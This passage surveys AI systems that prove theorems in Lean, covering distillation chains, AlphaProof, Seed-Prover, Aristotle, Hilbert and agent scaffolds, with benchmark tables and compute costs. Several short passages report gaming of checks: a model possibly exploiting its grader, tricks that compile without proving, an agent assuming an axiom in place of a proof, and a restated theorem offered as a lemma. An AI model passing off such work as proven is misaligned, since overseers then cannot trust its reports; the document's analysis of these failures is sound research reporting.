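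A small loss wouldn't rule out contamination either, since a model that has memorized a proof may still be able to adapt it to new numbers. The test does show that these provers' high scores don't depend on the exact wording of miniF2F's problems.

### The chain of teachers

Leang and colleagues stress that they built their checked training set mostly with open models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, plus a single one of 235 billion. (Their main teacher, at 32 billion, is slightly over that limit.) But those models had teachers of their own:

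| Prover | Source of its training proofs | Models that wrote or translated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, then itself | Goedel-Formalizer-V2, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.6-27B |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B and 671B), then itself | Goedel-Formalizer-V2, Qwen3-32B |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | A 7B prover guided by DeepSeek-V3's sketches, then itself | DeepSeek-V3, which stated the subgoals |

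DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671B model gave Lin and colleagues both complete proofs and examples of corrected ones. Producing the corrections took 144 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had itself begun with plans from DeepSeek-V3, a general model of the same size.

A larger model also contributed to the translation of problems into Lean. Lin and colleagues first trained Goedel-Formalizer-V2 on 50,000 Lean statements written by Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when Anthropic released it in 2025, together with its reasoning. The Pythagoras-Prover team then used this translator to build their own training set. Claude therefore influenced how the problems are stated in Lean, though it wrote none of the proofs.

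No frontier model of June 2026 wrote training data in Pythagoras-Prover's own pipeline. GPT-5.5 and Claude helped only to build the MiniF2F-ALF test. The largest direct contributor was Qwen3-235B, an open general model from 2025, which wrote 40% of the simplified problems in the easy tier. The help from frontier models therefore came through earlier generations. This makes a new small prover cheap to train, but that figure excludes the cost of the earlier models it learned from. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a prover also has to consider where its examples came from.

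In October 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues used Pythagoras-Prover-4B in turn as the starting point for another prover. Their model, described in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, selects one of several possible answers to a problem and proves it in the same output.

### Does a small prover need a teacher?

The alternative to distillation is self-training, in which a prover learns only from its own successful proofs. A fair comparison of the two would use the same starting model, statements and amount of computation, and change only the source of the proofs. None of the papers on Pythagoras-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reports such an experiment.

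Of the provers in Pythagoras-Prover's tables, Self-play Theorem Prover comes closest to being purely self-trained. This 7B model from 2025 makes up its own conjectures and learns by proving them. With 3,200 attempts it solved 65.0% of miniF2F, against 62.7% for the first Goedel-Prover, which also learned mainly from its own proofs. Later provers with stronger teachers solve far more with only 32 attempts. But they also start from newer general models and reason at length before writing a proof, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the teachers.

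Leang and colleagues report miniF2F scores from before and after their last stage. After training on the checked data alone, the 4B model solved 79.1% of the problems and the 32B model 84.0%. The finished models solved 86.1% and 89.8%. The improvement can't be credited to self-training alone, because the finished models had also been through reinforcement learning and had seen many new statements written by Qwen3.6-27B. Further training helped after the teacher's contribution ended, but the comparison doesn't show whether a teacher's proofs of the same statements would have helped more.

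There is some reason to think they wouldn't. Leang and colleagues tried using a 32B model to write proofs for a 4B one and found the training unstable, though they give no figures. *OptProver* (2026), which adapts an olympiad prover to the mathematics of optimization, avoids training directly on textbook proofs for a related reason, which is that the model may fail to learn from proofs whose style is too far from its own. Instead, the model searches for its own proofs of the textbook theorems and trains on those. But a model has to be fairly capable before it can find enough proofs to learn from, and both Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover got that initial ability from a teacher.

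### What Lean's filter guarantees

Filtering with Lean makes distillation safer than in most subjects, because every proof that passes is valid for its formal statement, even if the teacher is unreliable. Lean can't check proofs written in ordinary language. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to write such proofs, with another language model grading them, and its developers had to read a selection by hand to check whether the model was exploiting the grader.

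The guarantee doesn't cover whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. If a bad translation makes a problem false, no valid proof exists and the filter removes it. But a bad translation that makes a problem easier is more likely to get through. Lin, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepts a proof for 6 as well as for 3, the right answer.

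They turned this into a test. If a problem has a single answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. In their main experiment, on statements from three open translators, Lean accepted a proof for at least one answer in 46% of the statements and for two answers in 5.4%. A Lean filter keeps only statements that have a proof, and about 12% of those were proven mistranslations. Goedel's translator, the one behind Pythagoras-Prover, made the fewest detected errors, and translating the statements back should catch some of the rest. The test misses every mistranslation that still allows only one answer. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, produced a detectably wrong statement for 1.8% of the problems.

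An unfaithful statement may still be harmless in training. A prover learns correct Lean from a valid proof that 6 divides 12, even if that statement mistranslates the problem about the candies. The mistake matters more when someone later relies on the theorem, or when a benchmark counts the proof as a solution to the original problem.

A valid proof of a faithful statement may still teach the student little. One problem in Pythagoras-Prover's medium tier asks how many marshmallows a camp of 96 children needs, and its proof works out a few fractions and adds them up. The filter also favours such problems because it keeps only those the teacher can prove in a few attempts, and the length limit then removes the longest proofs. The student therefore sees far more short, routine arguments than long ones, which may partly explain why the 32B model solves 93% of miniF2F but only 14% of PutnamBench.

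## AlphaProof and Seed-Prover: specialized systems with very large compute

Pythagoras-Prover's 32-billion-parameter model solved 14% of PutnamBench, while AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, solved 56% of a PutnamBench test set. AlphaProof's proof network has only 3 billion parameters, fewer than even the 4-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover, although people often treat it as a much larger system. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper that describes AlphaProof, and its supplement both give the 3 billion figure. (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives 30 billion, which appears to be a mistake.) The network only proves theorems in Lean, so AlphaProof doesn't belong with the frontier general models. Both training it and running it on hard problems took a very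 large amount of computation.

### A small network inside a search

AlphaProof uses step-by-step search, as OpenAI's early prover did. For each proof state, the network produces six candidate tactics and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. Once Lean has run the tactics, the search program has to decide which branch to extend. Leaving out some constants, it picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

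$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n_a+1}, \qquad Q(a) = 0.99^{\,T-1}$$

Here *T* is the estimated number of steps left if the proof continues with *a*, so *Q* is close to 1 for a short proof and falls as the proof gets longer. The second term is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. *N* is the number of times the search has visited any tactic from this state, *n*ₐ is the number of visits to *a*, and *p*(*a*) is a flattened version of the probability the network gave the tactic. This rule comes from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

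Unlike a move in a game, one tactic can split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. At such a split, AlphaProof's search replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q*, which steers it towards the hardest subgoal. If one subgoal seems to need 3 steps and another 30, their values of 1 − *Q* are about 0.02 and 0.25, so the search starts with the longer one. If that subgoal cannot be proved, little time has gone into the other. AlphaProof also measures the length of a branching proof by its longest branch, which encourages it to split goals into subgoals of similar difficulty.

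Some of the resulting proofs are very short. In Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the task is to prove that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)*a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ < 1 for four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1. AlphaProof proved this with two tactics. The first uses Mathlib's weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to bound the product of powers by *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second passes this bound and a few hints to `nlinarith`, the same kind of nonlinear arithmetic tactic that helped GPT-f. The network had to find the right inequality and hints, and Lean's automation did the algebra.

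### Eighty million practice problems

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from this material so that it couldn't contain proofs of the test problems. The network then trained on 300,000 individual steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. This second stage took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day).

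Reinforcement learning used the most compute, and it needed far more formal problems than people had written. A fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general model, translated about a million problems into Lean, each in many different ways, to give about 80 million statements. The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the first translation was correct for 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. But AlphaProof could still practice on a mistranslated problem, even a false one, because it learned from disproofs as well as proofs.

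A scheduling program assigned the problems and chose at random whether each attempt should aim for a proof or a disproof. It favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time and enlarged the search after every failure. The network then trained on the steps of the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, with human-written steps from Mathlib making up one in ten examples.

AlphaProof's translation process, which was built around a general model, took about 100,000 TPU-days, and its reinforcement learning took about 80,000. By comparison, Pythagoras-Prover's developers decided against checking a few million proofs in Lean because it would have taken too much compute. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably out of reach for most academic groups.

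### Training on a single problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that problem, a method its developers call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. It then builds on the most promising variants for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of the network trains with the same reinforcement learning as before, but only on the original problem and its variants. As it learns to prove the easier variants, it may pick up techniques that work on the original.

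Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, which announced the 2024 result, outlined this loop. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in searches of up to ten minutes. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

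AlphaProof proved all three problems, and each took two to three days of test-time training. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

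Test-time training also makes it harder to trust a prover on the basis of earlier tests. Those tests covered a particular set of parameters, but the network that writes the final proof has since been retrained on material that another model wrote.

### What more compute buys

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof at four compute budgets. In the table below, the IMO set contains 258 past problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set contains the 189 PutnamBench problems from even-numbered years since 1990. The first two rows show results with search alone, and the last two show results with test-time training added.

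| Average compute per problem | miniF2F test set (corrected) | Past IMO problems | Putnam test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's 56.1% score covers only 189 of the PutnamBench problems, because the system had trained on the statements of the others.

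At the largest budget, 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof used about 94,500 TPU-days on the 189 problems, more than its main reinforcement learning used. Raising the budget from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem solved 20 more problems, at an average of more than 4,000 additional TPU-days each. The extra compute also helped more in some subjects than others. Even at 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 76% of the number theory problems.

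In the top row, which matters more for small provers, the 3-billion-parameter network solved 27.9% of the Putnam set with two minutes on one chip. Using other developers' published proofs, Hubert and colleagues calculated scores on the same problems of 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 1.6% for Kimina-Prover. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model had made up to 1,024 attempts per problem, which probably took more computation than two TPU-minutes. So AlphaProof already had most of its lead over the provers of early 2025 after training, without its very large test-time budgets, though practice on other Putnam problems may have contributed.

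This is good evidence that a model with a few billion parameters can be much better at proving theorems than the openly available small provers are. It does little to show that anyone can build such a prover without very large compute, or without a strong general model to supply the problems.

### Seed-Prover: proofs built from lemmas

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took a different approach. Its *Seed-Prover* (2025), published in July 2025, writes long stretches of Lean instead of single tactics, and it begins with lemmas, which are smaller theorems that help to prove the main one. The easy theorem from the discussion of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would look like this in the lemma style:

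```
lemma complete_square (x : ℝ) :
    x^2 - 2*x + 3 = (x - 1)^2 + 2 := by ring

lemma square_part (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2 := by positivity

theorem target (x : ℝ) : 0 < x^2 - 2*x + 3 := by
  linarith [complete_square x, square_part x]
```

DeepSeek's sketch kept the two intermediate claims inside the proof of the theorem. Here each claim is a separate lemma, so Lean can check it on its own, and it remains available even if the rest of the proof fails. Seed-Prover stores proved lemmas in a pool for use in later attempts at the same problem.

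Seed-Prover has three levels of effort. At the light level, it makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of what went wrong. Revision can greatly reduce the compute needed. Seed-Prover proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO this way with a budget equivalent to at most 256 proofs, but had needed 8,192 without revision. By contrast, Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model gained little more from two rounds of correction than from the same number of fresh proofs.

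The medium level also runs a light-level search on each difficult lemma. The heavy level begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem is about an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function is periodic, and another that it never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove every conjecture, and after several days it has a few thousand facts. It ranks them, partly by how hard they were to prove, and uses the top few hundred in its attempts on the problem itself.

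At the 2025 IMO, ByteDance's systems solved four of the six problems before the deadline and a fifth afterwards. A separate program, Seed-Geometry, solved one of the four, a geometry problem. For problems that required an answer, a general model, Seed1.6-Thinking, proposed candidate answers before experts translated the problems into Lean. On PutnamBench, Seed-Prover solved 201 of 657 problems at the light level and 331 when it could also use the medium level.

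### Seed-Prover 1.5: learning to work with Lean

The successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5*, appeared in December 2025. Its prover can call Lean, a search tool for Mathlib and a Python interpreter at any point. It sends Lean one lemma at a time and keeps those that pass, so it doesn't have to write them again. A single attempt can include up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens.

The prover learned to use these tools through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else. The training problems came from public collections and from textbooks, some at graduate level, that ByteDance had formalized. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate per attempt rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 and the average length from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The prover seems to have learned to rely less on trial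 and error. It also adapted its library searches to the subject, making one or two per attempt on Putnam problems and about ten on graduate algebra.

In the full system, two other models work alongside the prover. One, which ByteDance trained from its general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a proof in ordinary language. The other turns that proof into a Lean sketch with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. The prover then tries to prove or disprove the lemmas. If it can't settle one, the system writes a new ordinary-language proof of that lemma and breaks it into smaller lemmas, repeating this up to eight levels deep. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch needs revision.

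ByteDance trained the sketch-writing model with both formal and informal checks. Lean had to accept the sketch's structure, the sketch needed at least three lemmas, and a language model had to rate it as useful. The ordinary-language prover also checked each lemma, and a sketch with any false lemma failed. ByteDance found that refuting bad lemmas took fewer resources in ordinary language than in Lean.

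The examining model needs instructions about Lean's conventions, because some statements that look true are false in Lean. For example, Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0 and gives every divergent series the sum 0. These conventions can also help a prover. The formal version of Problem A1 from the 2000 Putnam says that infinitely many positive terms add up to a positive number *A*, but doesn't state that the series converges. AlphaProof's proof derives convergence from the fact that *A* is positive, since a divergent series would have the sum 0.

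The PutnamBench results for the two generations are:

| System | Compute per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, light | 64 to 256 proofs | 201 of 657 |
| Seed-Prover, medium | 18 H20-days | 331 of 657 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 8 attempts with up to 8 runs each | 359 of 660 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 580 of 660 |

An H20-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip. The full system solved most of its 580 problems within a few hours, but it didn't solve the last one until the 53rd hour. ByteDance didn't give the prover alone the same 10 H20-days, so the increase from 359 to 580 may come from the planning in ordinary language, the larger budget or both. The full system also raised the score from 57 to 80 on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, and from 10 to 33 on the harder FATE-X.

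*Seed-Prover 1.5* compares its system's 87.9% with AlphaProof's 56.1%, which it mistakenly describes as a score on the full benchmark. AlphaProof's score covers only 189 problems, of which it solved 106. Seed-Prover 1.5 still did better on those problems, assuming that all 189 statements are still in the current benchmark. It failed on 80 problems in total, so even if all 80 were among the 189, it solved the other 109. Its real margin on them is probably much larger. It also needed 10 chip-days per problem instead of AlphaProof's 500, although the saving isn't exactly fiftyfold because a day on an H20 isn't the same amount of computation as a day on a TPU.

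Neither of ByteDance's papers gives a parameter count for Seed-Prover, so the results can't show that it is a small prover or how much a model of a given size can do. They do show that a specialized prover can become much more efficient within half a year when it learns to use tools and receives plans in ordinary language.

ByteDance is also cautious about what the scores mean for research. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved formal statements of 15 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The developers call these problems relatively simple, and they did not count others that a faulty translation into formal language had made trivial. They argue that Putnam problems require no knowledge of particular papers, whereas progress on an open question usually requires combining results from many.

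### Aristotle: search and lemmas together

Aristotle, built by Harmonic, combines search like AlphaProof's with planning like Seed-Prover's. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a language model that proposes Lean steps and a search program that explores them, starting with the hardest subgoal. The model, which Harmonic calls "a large transformer", can reason in words before each step and leave comments in the proof for itself. The search program also detects when two routes lead to the same proof state, so it doesn't explore that state twice.

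The search runs inside a planning loop, which writes an informal proof, divides it into lemmas with very short proofs, and states the lemmas in Lean. The search attempts the lemmas before the main theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the loop keeps the proved lemmas and revises the rest.

Aristotle can also retrain while working on a problem. It learns from its own search records on the problem and its lemmas, whereas AlphaProof practises on variants that Gemini wrote. Harmonic found Aristotle's retraining especially useful for definitions that have few ready-made theorems in Mathlib, since the model has to learn how to combine basic facts about them.

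At the 2025 IMO, Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. As with the other two systems, a separate program handled geometry. Harmonic later opened Aristotle to outside users. By May 2026, they could use it from their own programs or a command line, as *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes. Others have since tested it on software in VeriSoftBench.

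### How much is left to the general model

All three systems are specialized provers, and all three draw on general models somewhere. AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system from Google DeepMind, goes further:

| System | What finds the Lean proofs | What a general model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A specialized network of 3 billion parameters | Gemini translates training problems, writes variants and guesses answers |
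| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A specialized prover with tools | Doubao-Seed-1.6 is the starting point for the model that plans in words |
| Aristotle | A specialized search model | A pretrained language model is the starting point for the search model |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Agents built on Gemini | Gemini does the proving |

Nexus replaces the small network with a general model, so its approach differs from AlphaProof's despite the shared name. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that Nexus solved several open Erdős problems without human help, though no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the solutions.

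General models also caught up in competitions. On the 2025 Putnam, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days of compute per problem. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (April 2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent uses a coding agent with no special training in formal proof. A one-problem lead is weak evidence that one system is stronger than another.

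## Hilbert and its successors: general models working with Lean

Numina-Lean-Agent's full score on the 2025 Putnam was announced in January 2026. Nine months earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without a scaffold, had proved little more than a third of miniF2F. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from scaffolds that let them build a proof in pieces. Hilbert, a scaffold from September 2025, falls between the old approach and the new one because it pairs a general model with a specialized prover.

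### Hilbert's division of labour

Human graders judged that general models could already solve just over 80% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language. Specialized provers wrote better Lean but were poor at using existing theorems and correcting their mistakes. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines the two, assigning each kind of model the work it does well.

The specialized prover first attempts the whole theorem four times. If every attempt fails, the general model searches Mathlib for useful theorems and writes a detailed proof in ordinary language. It then turns this proof into a Lean sketch, much as DeepSeek-V3 did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It restates each lemma as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that the main theorem follows from the lemmas.

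The specialized prover then makes four attempts at each lemma. If all four fail, the general model judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated, and revises the sketch if it isn't. If the lemma seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof using Lean's error messages, and gives up on a faulty proof that runs past 30 lines. Any lemma that remains unproved goes through the procedure again as a new theorem, up to five levels deep.

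One miniF2F problem, from a 2002 American contest, is to prove that if *n* is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/*n* is an integer, then *n* = 42. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671-billion-parameter model failed in over 8,000 attempts, while Hilbert proved it after one round of splitting it into lemmas. The first lemma rewrites the sum as (41*n* + 42)/(42*n*), and the second concludes that 42*n* divides 41*n* + 42. The third shows that the quotient is 1, since a quotient of 2 or more would require 41*n* + 42 to be at least 84*n*, which is impossible. So 41*n* + 42 = 42*n*, which gives *n* = 42.

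Splitting helps most with long proofs, where a prover that gets each step right 90% of the time almost always fails. Suppose someone divides a 100-step proof into 20 five-step lemmas, and Lean saves each lemma once it is proved. With eight attempts per lemma, the same prover has a 98% chance of proving all 20, and it writes at most as much text as eight full proofs. The difficulty is finding 20 true lemmas that together prove the theorem. Hilbert's proofs on PutnamBench average about 1,450 lines, and the longest has more than 15,000.

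### Planner against prover

Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its general model, and 88 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Both runs used Goedel-Prover-V2's 32-billion-parameter model as the specialized prover, so the difference comes from the general model and the compute it used.

The figure of 462 somewhat overstates the difference because Varambally and colleagues retried problems several times without tracking the compute. The table gives their PutnamBench results with a single run per problem. The first two rows show the specialized provers alone, with four attempts.

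| General model | Specialized prover | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 61.3% | – |
| None | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 74.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 96.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 94.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 98.4% | – |
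| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 99.2% | 55.9% |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro version still solved four times as many PutnamBench problems as the gpt-oss version. The gpt-oss version did no better than the 32B Goedel model alone with 184 self-corrected attempts, so a weak planner added little or nothing. In 87% of its failures, gpt-oss-120b never produced a usable sketch. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually got further, and it most often failed because it couldn't prove a lemma it had already stated.

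This comparison doesn't test planning alone, because the general model also judges lemmas, repairs errors and writes some of the short proofs. The Gemini version also used far more compute, averaging 24 million tokens per solved PutnamBench problem, compared with 2 million for the gpt-oss version.

Changing the specialized prover matters much less, at least on miniF2F. Alone, the 7B DeepSeek model (in a version that writes proofs without reasoning first) is 13 points behind the 32B Goedel model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro plans the proofs, it is two problems behind, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it is ahead. A small prover can therefore fill in much of the detail in competition proofs if a strong general model plans them. Varambally and colleagues didn't test the 7B model on PutnamBench, where the lemmas are harder.

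On the PutnamBench problems that Hilbert solved with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three quarters of all model calls went to Gemini, the general model.

### How little scaffolding is enough?

This raises the question of whether the specialized prover is needed at all. Ax-Prover, an agent from late 2025, gave a general model tools to edit files, inspect Lean code and search libraries. It solved 13.8% of PutnamBench in a single run. Requena, Letson and colleagues (*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, 2026) built a much simpler agent, AxProverBase, and added its parts one at a time to find out which parts of such a system matter.

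In AxProverBase, a general model proposes a proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for up to 50 rounds. If Lean accepts the proof and it contains no `sorry` or extra axioms, a second model checks that the theorem statement hasn't changed and looks for tricks that make code compile without proving the theorem.

The researchers tested the parts on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. Sampling complete proofs with no feedback worked badly, and extra samples helped only on the easier problems. Letting the model revise its last attempt brought the largest improvement. The second largest came from a memory of earlier attempts, which stopped the model from repeating mistakes. The best form of memory was a short set of notes that the model rewrote after each round. With these notes, it proved 7% more theorems on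 average and cost 20% less than when it was shown its last five attempts in full. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

Requena and colleagues then ran other general models in the same loop. Without it, each solved about 5% of the 100 problems in 20 attempts. In the loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Much of the difference came from bad imports rather than mathematical ability. The Gemini models kept trying to import parts of Lean and Mathlib that had moved or never existed, even though the prompt gave the correct versions. These imports caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. A general model's score in Lean may therefore reflect familiarity with the current library as much as reasoning ability.

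AxProverBase, which has no specialized prover, solved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench in one run with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly matching Hilbert's 55.9%. But Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Hilbert used, and AxProverBase could search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Requena and colleagues defend the web search by arguing that the main difficulty is writing valid Lean, not finding the argument. With web search allowed, the score mostly measures translation into Lean.

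They also claim a very large saving in tokens, giving budgets of 4.2 million per problem for AxProverBase and 1,880 million for Hilbert. But Hilbert used an average of 24 million on the problems it solved, so the saving on those is probably much smaller. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all its benchmarks, including failures.

Small specialized provers compare less well with general models outside competition mathematics. On FATE-H, the graduate algebra set on which Seed-Prover 1.5 scored 80%, AxProverBase scored 66% in one run, while Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 2% with 64 attempts. On LeanCat, a set of category theory problems, AxProverBase scored 59% in one run and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 5% with 32 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 without the loop scored only 12% in four attempts, so the general model needed the loop to do well. Small provers trained mainly on competition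 problems seem to transfer poorly to other areas.

### Numina-Lean-Agent and the 2025 Putnam

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *Numina-Lean-Agent* on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it tools to inspect proof states, try several tactics at once and search Mathlib. Two more tools let it get help from other models. In one, the "informal prover", Gemini 3 Pro writes a solution in ordinary language and then checks it three times, and the solution goes back for revision unless it passes every check. The other lets Claude ask another model for advice when it is stuck.

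The informal prover made the largest measured difference. The agent solved 4 of the 12 Putnam problems without it and 11 with it. The agent solved problem A5 only after splitting off its hardest lemma, which compares the numbers of permutations with different patterns of rises and falls, and working on it separately with a hint from GPT-5.2. The 12 out of 12 therefore required frontier models from three companies, though people often describe it as a result for Claude Opus 4.5.

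The budget was about $50 per problem for ten of the problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, which took 34 hours. Liu (2026) announced the result on the Lean community's forum in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*. Joseph Myers asked whether people had chosen these settings after seeing earlier attempts fail, and argued that, if so, the result looked more like a collaboration between humans and AI. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets afterwards and that the agent had separated the lemma on its own. But the paper reports that the model repeatedly got stuck on this lemma in earlier experiments and that the researchers "therefore" adopted the new strategy. The first 11 solutions are thus stronger evidence than the twelfth of what the agent can do unaided.

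The same forum thread shows why acceptance by Lean isn't enough. Eric Wieser tried the demo on a small theorem he hoped to add to Mathlib, and the agent finished by assuming an axiom instead of proving the result. Wieser admitted, and Myers confirmed, that the statement was probably false and so had no valid proof. Checking which axioms the theorem depends on would reveal the gap, as it does for `sorry`.

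The agent can also change statements, which small provers generally don't do. Two experts working with it formalized a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities in less than two weeks, producing more than 8,000 lines of Lean. Liu and colleagues report that it sometimes found and corrected wrong statements. Mathematicians may welcome this, but in a safety proof people rely on the statement, so somebody has to review every such correction.

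### LEAP: the same model in different scaffolds

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google and UCLA, contains the most useful comparison of scaffolds because several of its tests hold the general model fixed. Its system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and uses no specialized prover.

Like Hilbert, LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly and otherwise splits it into lemmas. Unlike Hilbert, it stores its progress in a graph where each theorem can have several alternative plans. Proving all the lemmas in any one plan is enough to prove the theorem. Different plans can share a lemma, so LEAP has to prove it only once. LEAP can also propose lemmas that the current plan doesn't need but a later one might.

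A separate call to the general model reviews each plan before it enters the graph, because Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem but not that they are easier to prove. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed on Putnam problem A5 in eight runs, although the full system had solved it within two. In one failure, it unfolded the definitions in a theorem, folded them back up, and proposed a "lemma" identical to the original theorem. This is only one problem, but any system that keeps splitting lemmas could get stuck in the same way.

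Kung and colleagues tested several systems on the 2025 Putnam and on their own Lean-IMO-Bench, which contains 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts formalized by hand. The two models without a scaffold had 128 attempts per problem, and the other systems had two runs. Numina-Lean-Agent's Putnam score comes from its developers rather than from these tests.

| System | General model | Putnam 2025 (of 12) | Lean-IMO-Bench (of 60) |
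|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | None | 0 | 3 |
| No scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 7 |
| Hilbert, with Goedel's 32B model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 13 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 20 |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's own model | 9 | 29 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, advised by Gemini | 12 | 36 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 42 |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems (70%), and Aristotle solved 29 (48%). Kung and colleagues say general models start at under 10%, but in their own results Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 7, or just under 12%. The LEAP scaffold therefore raised the same model's score sixfold. Part of the gain comes from sharing lemmas, since a version of LEAP without lemma sharing solved 34.

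The model inside the scaffold still matters. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 36 problems with Claude Opus 4.5 and 20 with Gemini alone, which fits Requena and colleagues' finding that Claude models were better at Lean. Hilbert, the only scaffold that added an openly available specialized prover to Gemini, did worst. The scaffolds differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the prover was useless.

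The team that built LEAP also built the benchmark and ran its competitors, so an independent rerun would be worthwhile. LEAP still leads Aristotle by 40 to 28 when the 14 geometry problems, which are hard to express in Lean without special tools, are excluded. LEAP solved only 2 of those and Aristotle 1.

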